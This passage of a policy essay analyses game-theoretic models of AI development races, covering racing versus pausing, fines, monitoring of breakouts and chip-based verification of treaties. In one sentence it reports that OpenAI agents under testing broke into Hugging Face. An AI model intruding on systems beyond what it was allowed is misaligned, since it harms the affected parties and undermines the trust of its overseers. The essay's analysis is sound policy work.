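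Two episodes from the Cold War illustrate the effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without proving his claims, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The US rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Also in 1957, the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik. The US, which was close behind, reordered its priorities and launched its own satellite four months later.

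These cases make the mechanism plausible but don't test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model. The missile case also fits poorly because the model describes a race to invent a technology, and much of the American response was to build more of a weapon the United States already had.

In one extension that seems especially relevant to AI, the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster. Both sides then invest less in safety, because each gets less protection from its own caution. AI developers are in this position whenever a trailing company's model could cause a serious accident.

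### Two states choosing whether to race or pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let states consider catastrophe worse than defeat. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work, or to pause to make it safe. Their choices depend on four quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start.
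- The winner's advantage, *W*, is how much better it is to get there first than second. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for both states, so that catastrophe is worth −*C*.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how far luck can outweigh a head start.

Compared with pausing, racing improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the chance that a winning state causes a catastrophe from zero to 15 per cent.

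Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses wins 82 per cent of the time, which is worth about 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is less than 0.5 when *C* exceeds 1.59, so each state will then pause if the other does. If the rival races, a state that pauses has only an 18 per cent chance of winning, and pausing is better only when *C* exceeds 8.86.

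The formulas in the paper's appendix give the same two thresholds when one state is ahead. With Δ = 0.2, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice.

| *C* at which a state pauses | Either state, Δ = 0 | Leader, Δ = 0.2 | Laggard, Δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If its rival pauses | above 1.59 | any value | above 3.56 |
| Even if its rival races | above 8.86 | above 1.35 | above 16.38 |

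Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four situations, three of which occur when neither state is ahead. Below 1.59, both states race (Preemption). Between 1.59 and 8.86, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both equilibria (Trust). Above 8.86, both states pause (Safe Harmony).

With a gap of 0.2, the trust dilemma disappears. Both states race when *C* is below 1.35, and both pause when it is above 3.56. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, a situation called Subversion. Reassuring the leader wouldn't help, because it is already pausing.

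Both states can end up racing only because the laggard does. At *C* = 1, the leader would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard would race either way, so the leader races too. A remedy that changed only the laggard's choice would stop both from racing.

*The IAEA Solution* analyses one such remedy, a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries. Some laggards don't need this incentive. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

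The thresholds depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows. For level states, lowering *W* to 0.7 reduces the first threshold from 1.59 to 0.81. Raising σ to 0.2 reduces it to 0.76, because racing then does less to secure victory. But if racing carries a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, the threshold rises to 2.93.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. Such surveys cover AI's overall risk, but the model's input should be the extra risk from racing instead of pausing, which could be much smaller or larger. The model also uses the 15 per cent to set how much speed a state gains by racing, although danger and speed need not rise together.

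"Pause" also has an unusual meaning in this model. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and collects the prize. The model therefore supports a temporary halt for safety work more than the lasting ban many campaigners want.

### Two firms choosing how fast to go

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a developer can slow down, watch its rival and speed up again, instead of choosing once between racing and pausing. Two firms choose their development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that the world can handle without risk, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Firms that move along with the threshold are "pacing".

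If either firm's capability rises above the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits permanently. The risk can increase as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

The simplest case has a constant risk of disaster per unit of time whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Take α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5. Racing together increases each firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 0.5, compared with pacing together. Against a rival that always races, a leader that slows to the threshold's speed gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α, or 1, in return for a spell without risk. These two figures divide the possibilities into three regions:

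- **Only racing.** When the risk is below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. They are in a deadlock.
- **Both.** When the risk is between 0.5 and 1, pacing and racing are both equilibria, as in a trust dilemma.
- **Only pacing.** When the risk is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down even against a rival that races.

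At a risk of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing together is worth about 16 per cent more to each firm than racing together, but the firms may still race if each expects the other to.

Faster safety progress favours pacing because it reduces what a firm gains by racing. Raising *g* to 0.8 lowers the boundaries from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, so firms facing a risk of 0.9 would no longer be stuck in a race. A higher risk at every distance above the threshold also favours pacing. Patience favours pacing too when the risk rises with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangers that come later in a race. But if the risk rises gradually from zero, some firms can remain stuck in a race even when safety advances almost as fast as they do.

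Pacing can require the leader to give up its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's main pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader may wait for it. If safety is too far behind, the leader keeps racing. It would probably be hard to persuade US policymakers to accept an agreement that let Chinese developers catch up.

Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if anyone stops pacing. This works if the threat is credible, each firm sees the other's progress right away, and both would always prefer pacing together to racing together. Whether either firm would like to race alone then matters little, because its rival would respond immediately. We don't know whether Anthropic would rather keep an agreement or break it alone, but this would matter less with fast, reliable monitoring.

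### Hidden progress

Companies train and use models internally before they release them, so rivals see their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by making a firm's capability visible only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly starts racing can then build a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

An agreement can survive a longer delay when the risk is higher, so firms that fear disaster less need faster monitoring. With the same α, β, *g* and discount rate, their formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61 units of time at a risk of 0.9. That is long enough for a racing firm to more than triple its profits if its rival's capability stays fixed. At a risk of 0.6, the maximum is only about 0.09 units, in which profits would grow by a fifth. Below 0.5 no delay is short enough, and from 1 upwards pacing can survive any delay.

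In this model, only released systems create profit or danger. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so unreleased systems can do harm too. If they can also cause the disaster that firms fear, a firm that races in secret endangers itself sooner and so has less reason to cheat. But it also exposes everyone else to a danger they can't see, and a firm that makes money from its systems before releasing them has more reason to cheat.

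Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators who work inside the company. Information about rivals could be dangerous in the earlier models, where each side makes one choice and can't respond to what the other does. When the parties can respond, information can help sustain an agreement, as Emery-Xu and colleagues also recognise. Evaluators might provide much of this benefit with less danger by reporting whether each company is keeping to the agreed pace, without publishing how close the companies are.

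### Would winning be decisive?

The winner's advantage (*W*) matters as much as the fear of catastrophe (*C*) in working out what kind of race the actors are in. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with σ = 0.1, if *W* is below about 0.39, each of two evenly matched states would pause if the other did, even with *C* at 0. Defenders of racing think the true value of *W* is close to 1.

Their case rests on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of cognitive work. They expect whoever controls it first to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. AGI could automate most labour and research, including AI research, so a small head start might quickly become a huge one, and economic superiority would lead to military superiority. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024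 that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage". The US government's AI Action Plan calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that being first is enough. They think a country might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals, and that such a lead would be hard to get for several reasons. Each further advance may cost more, while followers can learn from the leader's models. AI companies can't yet keep well-resourced states from stealing their models. A country about to fall under a rival's control might sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres. Turning AI into military power may also require large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to build.

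They grant that AI could improve so quickly by doing its own research that followers never catch up. But they reply that a developer moving that fast is also more likely to lose control of its AI, and a country that doesn't control its AI can't use it to dominate anyone.

To show how these points affect the race, they start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because it is dangerous, and for racing alone to 3 because it may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, since a country whose rival holds back now gets 3 either way. But if the rival races, racing still gives 1 instead of 0, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. The table would represent a trust dilemma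 only if racing alone were worth less than 3.

They may be right that it is. They set aside the possibility that extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. If it were, the payoff from racing alone would be even lower. They also argue that when one country holds back, its rival becomes less likely to race, an effect that a table of simultaneous choices can't show.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, takes the more pessimistic view. Overfishing eventually destroys the fishery, which leaves less for cheats to take and makes cooperation more attractive. A lead in AI doesn't run out in this way. The post adds that countries will race for the prize as long as their leaders believe in it, even if it isn't real. In its view, evidence that racers are likely to lose control of what they build could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

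Current evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The four-month gap between freely downloadable models and the best closed ones suggests that leads are hard to keep. But if AI increasingly speeds up its own development, a four-month lead could mean a much larger difference in capability. A planner can watch whether followers take longer to match each new frontier model as AI does more of the research. If they do, the case for a decisive advantage is stronger.

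### How far to trust the models

All of these models treat each company or state as a single rational actor. But a minister facing an election, or an executive about to sell shares, may care less about later years than the country or company does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that impatience favours racing.

Most of the models also have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is one of these, though it acknowledges that the AGI race may include private companies and smaller states. It also assumes that both players learn about safety at the same fixed rate. But a developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may race to keep them from winning, even if it fears catastrophe as much as anyone.

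Actors respond to the danger they perceive, whatever the true danger is. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control has risen since 2023, citing experts' warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. That may be true of researchers and the public, but Trump has rejected a slowdown, and his view counts for more in this model than a poll does. One sceptical state is enough to start a race. Suppose two states are level, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before, but one puts *C* at 5 and the other at 1. The sceptical state races whatever its rival does. The worried state would pause if its rival did, but since its rival races, it races too.

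When racing and restraint are both equilibria, the models can't predict which one the actors will choose, so a planner needs other evidence of what each actor expects the others to do.

Since nobody can measure *C*, *W* or the risk from racing precisely, the planner should repeat the diagnosis across the plausible range of each. A quantity's exact value matters only if changing it within that range changes the diagnosis. In that case, the planner should find out more about the quantity or choose a plan that works for either kind of race. A planner who mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a trust dilemma gets an agreement that its members have reason to break. The opposite mistake adds unnecessary penalties, which usually does less harm unless the penalties are harsh enough to keep a willing actor from joining.

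## Testing whether each actor would join and then comply

A planner who knows what kind of race the actors are in can draft terms to suit it. Each actor then has three options: stay out, join and follow the rules, or join and secretly break them. The terms work for an actor only if joining and following the rules is worth at least as much to it as either alternative.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) sets two similar tests for a government that licenses AI models. The rules must ensure compliance with the government's requirement, and companies that comply must still want to enter the market.

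### The two conditions

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *V* | What membership is worth to the actor, compared with staying out |
| *K* | The cost of following the rules |
| *G* | The extra gain from secretly breaking them |
| *H* | The cost of hiding a violation |
| *F* | The loss from a penalty, such as a fine or a cancelled licence |
| *p* | The chance that a cheat suffers the penalty |
| *q* | The chance that an honest member suffers it by mistake |

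An honest member can expect *V* − *K* − *qF*. A cheat saves *K* and gains *G*, but it pays *H* and risks the penalty, so it can expect *V* + *G* − *H* − *pF*. Staying out counts as zero. The participation condition says that honest membership must be worth at least zero:

*V* − *K* ≥ *qF*.

The compliance condition says that honest membership must be worth at least as much as cheating:

(*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ *G* + *K* − *H*.

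*V* doesn't appear in the compliance condition because a member that cheats still gets the value of membership. A benefit that goes to every member regardless of conduct can lead many actors to sign a treaty without giving any of them a reason to comply. If a member loses the benefit when inspectors catch it cheating, that loss counts toward *F* and does give members a reason to comply. The burden of following the rules, *K*, appears in both conditions, so reducing it makes both easier to meet.

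*V* counts staying out as zero, so it depends on what the others would do if an actor refused. If they would go ahead without it, the actor could benefit from a safer world while developing AI as it liked, and *V* might be negative. If its refusal would end the plan and lead to a general race, *V* could be large. The planner has to work out which would happen before estimating *V*.

### The range of workable fines

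Rearranging the two conditions gives a lower and an upper limit on the penalty:

(*G* + *K* − *H*) / (*p* − *q*) ≤ *F* ≤ (*V* − *K*) / *q*.

Below the lower limit, actors gain more by cheating than by being honest. Above the upper limit, honest actors stay out because the risk of a wrongful penalty outweighs what they gain by joining.

In an illustration from August 2026, a non-specialist sets *V* at 0.48, *K* at 0.20, *G* at 0.35 and *H* at 0.10, in units that could be billions of euros. A member that cheats has a 50 per cent chance of a penalty, and an honest member has a 6 per cent chance. The lower limit is then 0.45/0.44, or 1.023, and the upper limit is 0.28/0.06, or 4.667. The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are made up, so the example shows only how the limits behave.

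| Penalty | Join and comply | Join and cheat | Stay out | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0 | Cheat |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0 | Comply |
| 5 | −0.02 | −1.77 | 0 | Stay out |

With a penalty of 0.5, every developer in this position would join and none would comply, so a count of signatures would wrongly suggest that the plan had succeeded.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, credit economists' well-known argument for very large fines to Gary Becker, who pointed out in 1968 that a government can raise a fine, inspect less often and deter just as well at lower cost. Taken to its limit, the argument implies the largest possible fine and very few inspections. This approach works much less well when inspectors make mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell explain that letting off the guilty and punishing the innocent both weaken deterrence, because deterrence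 depends on the difference between what a company expects to pay if it cheats and if it doesn't. Punishing the innocent also discourages people from taking part in activities that benefit society.

Doubling the chance of a wrongful penalty to 12 per cent narrows the range of workable fines to between 1.18 and 2.33. Once the chance exceeds about 19 per cent, no fine works. More inspections of the same quality don't help much. If *p* and *q* both rise by half, to 75 and 9 per cent, the limits fall to 0.68 and 3.11. The planner can then use smaller fines, but the upper limit stays about four and a half times the lower one unless inspections become more accurate.

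Wrongful penalties are a serious worry in AI because the rules would cover things that are hard to define, such as whether a training run counts as an improvement in capability. A developer could interpret the rules honestly and still fail an inspection. Polinsky and Shavell add that people often take excessive precautions to avoid being mistakenly found at fault. A developer that did so would face a higher *K*, and raising *K* from 0.20 to 0.30 moves the limits to 1.25 and 3.0.

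The illustration also assumes that membership is worth more when the plan covers more of the industry. *V* is 0.8 times the share of frontier capacity that has joined and can be credibly inspected, which is 60 per cent in the example. If that share falls to 30 per cent, the upper limit on the fine drops to 0.67, below the lower limit, so no fine works. The share must reach about 33 per cent for any fine to work. Terms that would hold an established agreement together can therefore fail to attract its first members.

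### A pause between two countries

Nobody can reliably fine the United States or China, so if one breaks a pause, the other's main response is to stop pausing too. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out when that response is enough to deter a violation.

In his scenario, two countries agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. The laggard is six months behind the leader. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and if the laggard refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret. Secretly advancing while the other side keeps to the agreement is a breakout. If monitoring exposes the breakout within the response window, while a response can still prevent it from becoming decisive, the other country restarts its own programme and the two race.

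The payoffs before either country pays for monitoring are as follows, with the leader's first.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan calculates these numbers from simpler ones. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Full strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries expect to split evenly unless one breaks out unanswered and gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that advances.

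Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

The compliance condition determines the minimum monitoring required. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time and 1.0 if somebody does. If the chance of timely discovery is *x*, its expected payoff from breaking out is 3.2 − 2.2*x*. Complying is worth 2.5, so *x* must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

Gan converts that chance into an amount of monitoring by assuming that findings of a breakout occur at random, at an average rate of *m* a month. The chance of at least one finding within *w* months is then 1 − e^(−*mw*). A 32 per cent chance within 12 months requires a rate of 0.0319 findings a month. At that rate, the average wait for a finding is about 31 months, much longer than the 12-month window.

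The participation condition limits how much monitoring both countries will accept. Without monitoring costs, mutual restraint gives each country 2.5, which is 1.5 more than the 1.0 it would get by racing. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 a month. An agreement can therefore work at any rate between 0.0319 and 0.0556. Both countries prefer the lowest rate, which lowers each payoff by 0.86 and leaves 1.64, well above the payoff from racing.

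*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which an AI agreement could work with far less reliable verification than in a prisoner's dilemma. It says the many people who assume that verification must be almost perfect are probably picturing a prisoner's dilemma. Gan's example suggests that even a prisoner's dilemma may not need near-perfect verification. In it, a one-in-three chance of discovery deters the country from breaking out because it has much more to lose by restarting the race (1.5) than to gain by doing so undetected (0.7).

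The example is close to a trust dilemma. By the same formulas, a lone breakout would be worth no more than mutual restraint if the breakout's chance of causing catastrophe were 34 per cent instead of 20. Monitoring would then be useful only for assuring each country that its rival was pausing.

### Deterrence is not assurance

At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that attempted a breakout would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. That level makes an attempt a bad bet, but it gives the other country little protection if its rival tries anyway.

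A rival might secretly break the agreement because the planner has misjudged its payoffs. If it valued strategic control at 5 instead of 4, the chance of discovery would have to be 39 per cent to deter it, so monitoring designed for 32 per cent would fail. Leaders can also be overconfident about their ability to hide a programme. A planner should therefore aim for a chance of discovery well above the minimum if the parties can afford it.

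In Gan's example, even if both countries spent their whole gain from cooperating on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would still succeed 51 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 5 per cent would take monitoring that produces 0.25 findings a month, which would cost each country 6.7, more than four times what either gains. The cost of monitoring would have to fall from 27 to about 6 per unit before both countries would pay for that much.

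This difference could make a treaty harder to ratify. A negotiator may rightly be satisfied that no party would gain by cheating, while a legislature may reasonably want to know whether inspectors would catch it.

### The shrinking response window

Companies can keep installing chips during a pause on capability research. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause, so a breakout that begins later has more computing power and takes less time to catch up with the leader's frozen capability.

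At the start, the laggard would need 12 months to close its six-month gap, because about 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's discoveries, and this source disappears as it catches up. If both sides honestly pause for 24 months, the gap stays the same size, but the laggard could then close it in 5.74 months. If the leader can restart instantly, it would have the same 5.74 months to respond.

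| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters (findings a month) | Value of the agreement after paying for it | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

As the window shortens, the countries must monitor more intensively to keep the same 32 per cent chance of discovering a breakout in time. After month 18.9, the window falls below 6.89 months, and the monitoring costs more than the 1.5 that each country gains from the agreement. At month 24, the countries could still monitor enough to deter a breakout, but neither would want to pay for it.

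The cost of monitoring matters a great deal.

| Cost per unit of monitoring | Most that both will pay for (findings a month) | Shortest workable window (months) | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 (half) | 0.111 | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| 27 | 0.056 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| 54 (double) | 0.028 | 13.79 | Never works |

At half the cost, the agreement works until month 31.8 of the 36. After that, too little of the pause remains for a breakout to succeed before the leader restarts on schedule, so the game no longer applies. At double the cost, the countries would need a window of 13.79 months but have only 12, so the agreement can't begin. The highest cost at which it can begin is 47. This is a strong reason to develop cheaper verification technology before negotiations start.

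Slow reactions also shorten the window. The last workable month falls from 18.9 to 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart after a finding, and to 10.9 if it needs two. Similarly, if a treaty set a fixed one-year deadline for detecting violations, a deadline that seemed adequate at the start would be too long by month 12, when a new breakout could succeed in 8.61 months.

The visible gap between the two countries is therefore a poor guide to how safe an agreement is. The planner also needs to know how fast the country that is behind could advance if it started today. When Gan assumes that computing power doubles every three months, the agreement stops working after month 10.9, so limits on new chips could make it last longer even if capability research had already stopped. The parties could also schedule an earlier restart, or tighten the detection deadline as the pause went on. If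 they also commit to equal safety research, which makes the pause itself safer, Gan estimates that the agreement works until month 25.5.

Closely matched countries start with less time. A laggard that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and neither side would pay for that at a unit cost of 27. Halving that cost would make an agreement possible, at least at the start.

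### Would the injured country really restart?

Monitoring deters a breakout only if the other country's threat to restart is credible, meaning that it would prefer to restart once it detected the breakout. In the example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6.

A country's threat to race if its rival cheats can lose its credibility when racing becomes more dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe in a race between the two rises above about 53 per cent, and everything else stays the same, the country that was cheated does better by letting its rival win than by joining a race that would probably destroy both. The rival can work this out in advance, so no amount of monitoring will deter it from cheating.

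The payoffs in Gan's game are based on a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, but in the scenario that supplies his response windows, the chance is 80 per cent from the start of the pause. With the scenario's risks, the threat to restart becomes credible only at month 6.1, once safety research has made a race more survivable, and the agreement works only from then until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is credible immediately, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement works only until month 0.1.

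In the simpler models of AI races, more fear of catastrophe generally favoured restraint. Here it makes mutual restraint more valuable but also weakens the threat to resume racing, which helps keep both sides compliant. A government that publicly says it would never race again, even if sincere, may encourage its rival to break the agreement. A planner who expects this problem needs another response to violations, such as economic sanctions, that the injured country would still be willing to use.

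### What the two-country game leaves out

Gan presents his payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, and says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last.

The game also treats each review date as a separate, single round of decisions and doesn't model repeated renewals or renegotiation. Renewal could help, as repeated dealings do in Telser's theory. But if both countries can foresee that the agreement will stop working after month 18.9, each may want to leave before the other does, so the agreement could unravel sooner.

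Gan gives less attention to the leader's breakout than to the laggard's, and assumes that the laggard always has 12 months to respond if the leader breaks out. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, and a leader needs 12 months' worth of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, the agreement stops working after month 12.4.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that a laggard wins the full prize by overtaking the leader's frozen capability. In the scenario, a laggard that broke out at the start and met no response for 36 months would temporarily overtake the leader. But the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If only that final milestone matters, the laggard's breakout isn't decisive. The game fits cases where a temporary lead is itself useful, such as when a country could use it to attack its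 rival's systems.

The game assumes that every finding is true, so neither country restarts the race by mistake. If there were a 10 per cent chance that a false finding would end a pause both sides were keeping, complying would be worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, and the required chance of catching a real breakout would rise from 32 to 39 per cent. False findings would therefore weaken deterrence and make joining less attractive, as they do in a system of fines.

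Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when monitoring is affordable, so an agreement that passes both tests could still fail if each side expects the other to race.

### When would a leader join?

The participation condition is hardest to meet for an actor that expects to win. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a report series on AI chips with built-in devices for proving or restricting how people use them, apply it to two rival states. Each state values an agreement between equals at 1. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Winning safely is worth *U*, the chance that a race ends in catastrophe is *r*, and a state's chance of winning is *w*. A state should join if

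*U* × (1 − *r*) × *w* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie consider a *U* of 1.5 or less and an *r* of at least 0.1 reasonable. If *U* is 1.5 and *r* is 0.1, a state should join if its chance of winning is below 74 per cent. They say a leader with an 80 per cent chance might still join, given plausible values. But with 1.5 and 0.1, that leader would narrowly refuse, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1 for joining.

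Fairly small changes would bring it in. The leader would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above 17 per cent, or if it valued winning below 1.39. Above a risk of 1 − 1/*U*, which is 33 per cent here, even a state certain to win the race should join. (Aarne and Petrie print this last threshold as 1/*U*, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/*U*.)

Aarne and Petrie assume that defeat is as bad as catastrophe, which makes joining look better than it probably is. They acknowledge that states would usually rather lose to a rival than go extinct. If losing without a catastrophe is worth 0.3, racing is worth 1.13 to the leader instead of 1.08.

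Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader. With their original numbers, the leader needs an agreement worth at least 1.08. The laggard has a 20 per cent chance of winning, so racing is worth 0.27 to it, while an equal agreement is worth 1. It could give up the extra 0.08 the leader needs, or much more, and still be far better off than in a race.

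Whether such a bargain exists depends on how much both states value winning. If a concession is worth as much to the state receiving it as to the state making it, an equal agreement gives them a total of 2 to divide, and racing gives them a total of *U* × (1 − *r*), where *U* is the value of winning and *r* is the risk of catastrophe. When that risk is 10 per cent, a bargain is possible only if *U* is below about 2.2. Aarne and Petrie say that a state which valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount might have a *U* of 2 to 10, and for most of that range no concession would work.

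Overconfidence can also prevent a bargain. If both states think they have an 80 per cent chance of winning, each demands 1.08, for a total of 2.16 when only 2 is available. Convincing one of them that it is less likely to win might then do more to secure a bargain than a better offer would.

A concession may be enough to persuade the leader to join but not to comply. Suppose the leader could raise its chance of winning from 80 to 90 per cent by joining and then secretly restarting. Cheating would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.22, so the leader would sign an agreement worth 1.08 and then break it. If the laggard hands over the whole concession at signing, the leader keeps it even if it cheats. The laggard should therefore offer something it can stop supplying, such as access to its markets.

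The most obvious concession is for the laggard to accept staying behind, as China would under Amodei's proposal. In Gan's game, this concession could make the agreement fail sooner. Each country keeps, within the agreement, the share of strategic control that it would expect from a race. When the leader's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the agreement stops working after month 2.9 instead of month 18.9, because the laggard gains less by complying and more by breaking out. By the same formulas, the agreement can't begin if the leader's share is 65 per cent. A planner who improves the terms for a reluctant leader therefore has to test the laggard's compliance again.

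## Choosing how violations will be detected

The chance of catching a violation depends on who is looking, where, and with what tools, but the compliance condition is written as if the planner already knew that chance.

Four properties of a detection method affect whether an actor complies. The method must be likely enough to catch a violation, and fast enough for others to respond before the violator benefits. It should raise few false alarms, because an actor that expects to be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. Its findings must also be credible to whoever decides on the response, such as a president, a court or a group of allied governments.

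False alarms make findings less convincing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and its detection method catches half of all cheats but also flags 6 per cent of honest parties. In 1,000 such cases, the method would flag 25 of the 50 cheats and 57 of the 950 honest parties, so the chance that a flagged rival is cheating is only about 30 per cent. If the method flagged just 1 per cent of honest parties, the chance would be about 72 per cent. A government might reasonably restart a dangerous race at 72 per cent but not at 30 per cent, and a rival that knows this has little to fear from the less accurate method.

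### Where a violation could happen

Most proposed AI treaties work by controlling chips, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under monitoring, which they call the control regime. That leaves three tasks:

- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, so that every new chip goes into a monitored facility
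- detecting hidden capacity, meaning existing chips outside the regime
- preventing escape, so that nobody uses monitored chips to break the rules

Governments could probably control new chips, because very few companies can make them. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the high-speed memory. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. At monitored facilities, inspectors who doubt what the chips are doing can have the power cut as a last resort.

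Hidden capacity is the hardest of the three. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of them. Smaller sites are harder to find, as these examples show. Sizes are given in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power use | What could give it away |
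|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Very little, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten define the enforcement breaking point as the threshold at which a violation needs so little computing power that the policy stops working. They put it at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents for satellite detection. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. After a tenfold reduction, a violation that once required a 10,000-chip site would need only 1,000 chips, and satellites would probably miss it.

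A strict limit can be harder to enforce than a loose one because breaking it takes fewer chips, which are easier to hide. Some proposals would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of an H100's peak. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break the lowest limit in 29 days. Breaking the highest limit within a year would take about 80,000 chips, which would be difficult to hide. One proposal would also monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and a cluster of that size is far too small for a satellite to detect.

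The 10,000-chip figure could be too high or too low. It rests on a single analysis of satellite images, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But the figure holds only if nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimate that about a million chips may be unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Governments could at least stop that number from growing if they start tracking new chips before they agree on a treaty.

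### What each method can and cannot reveal

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and data-centre inspection | How many chips exist, who owns them, and where large sites are | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are computing |
| Hardware that attests to its own use | Whether a known chip did the work its owner declared | Chips without the hardware, and skilled tampering |
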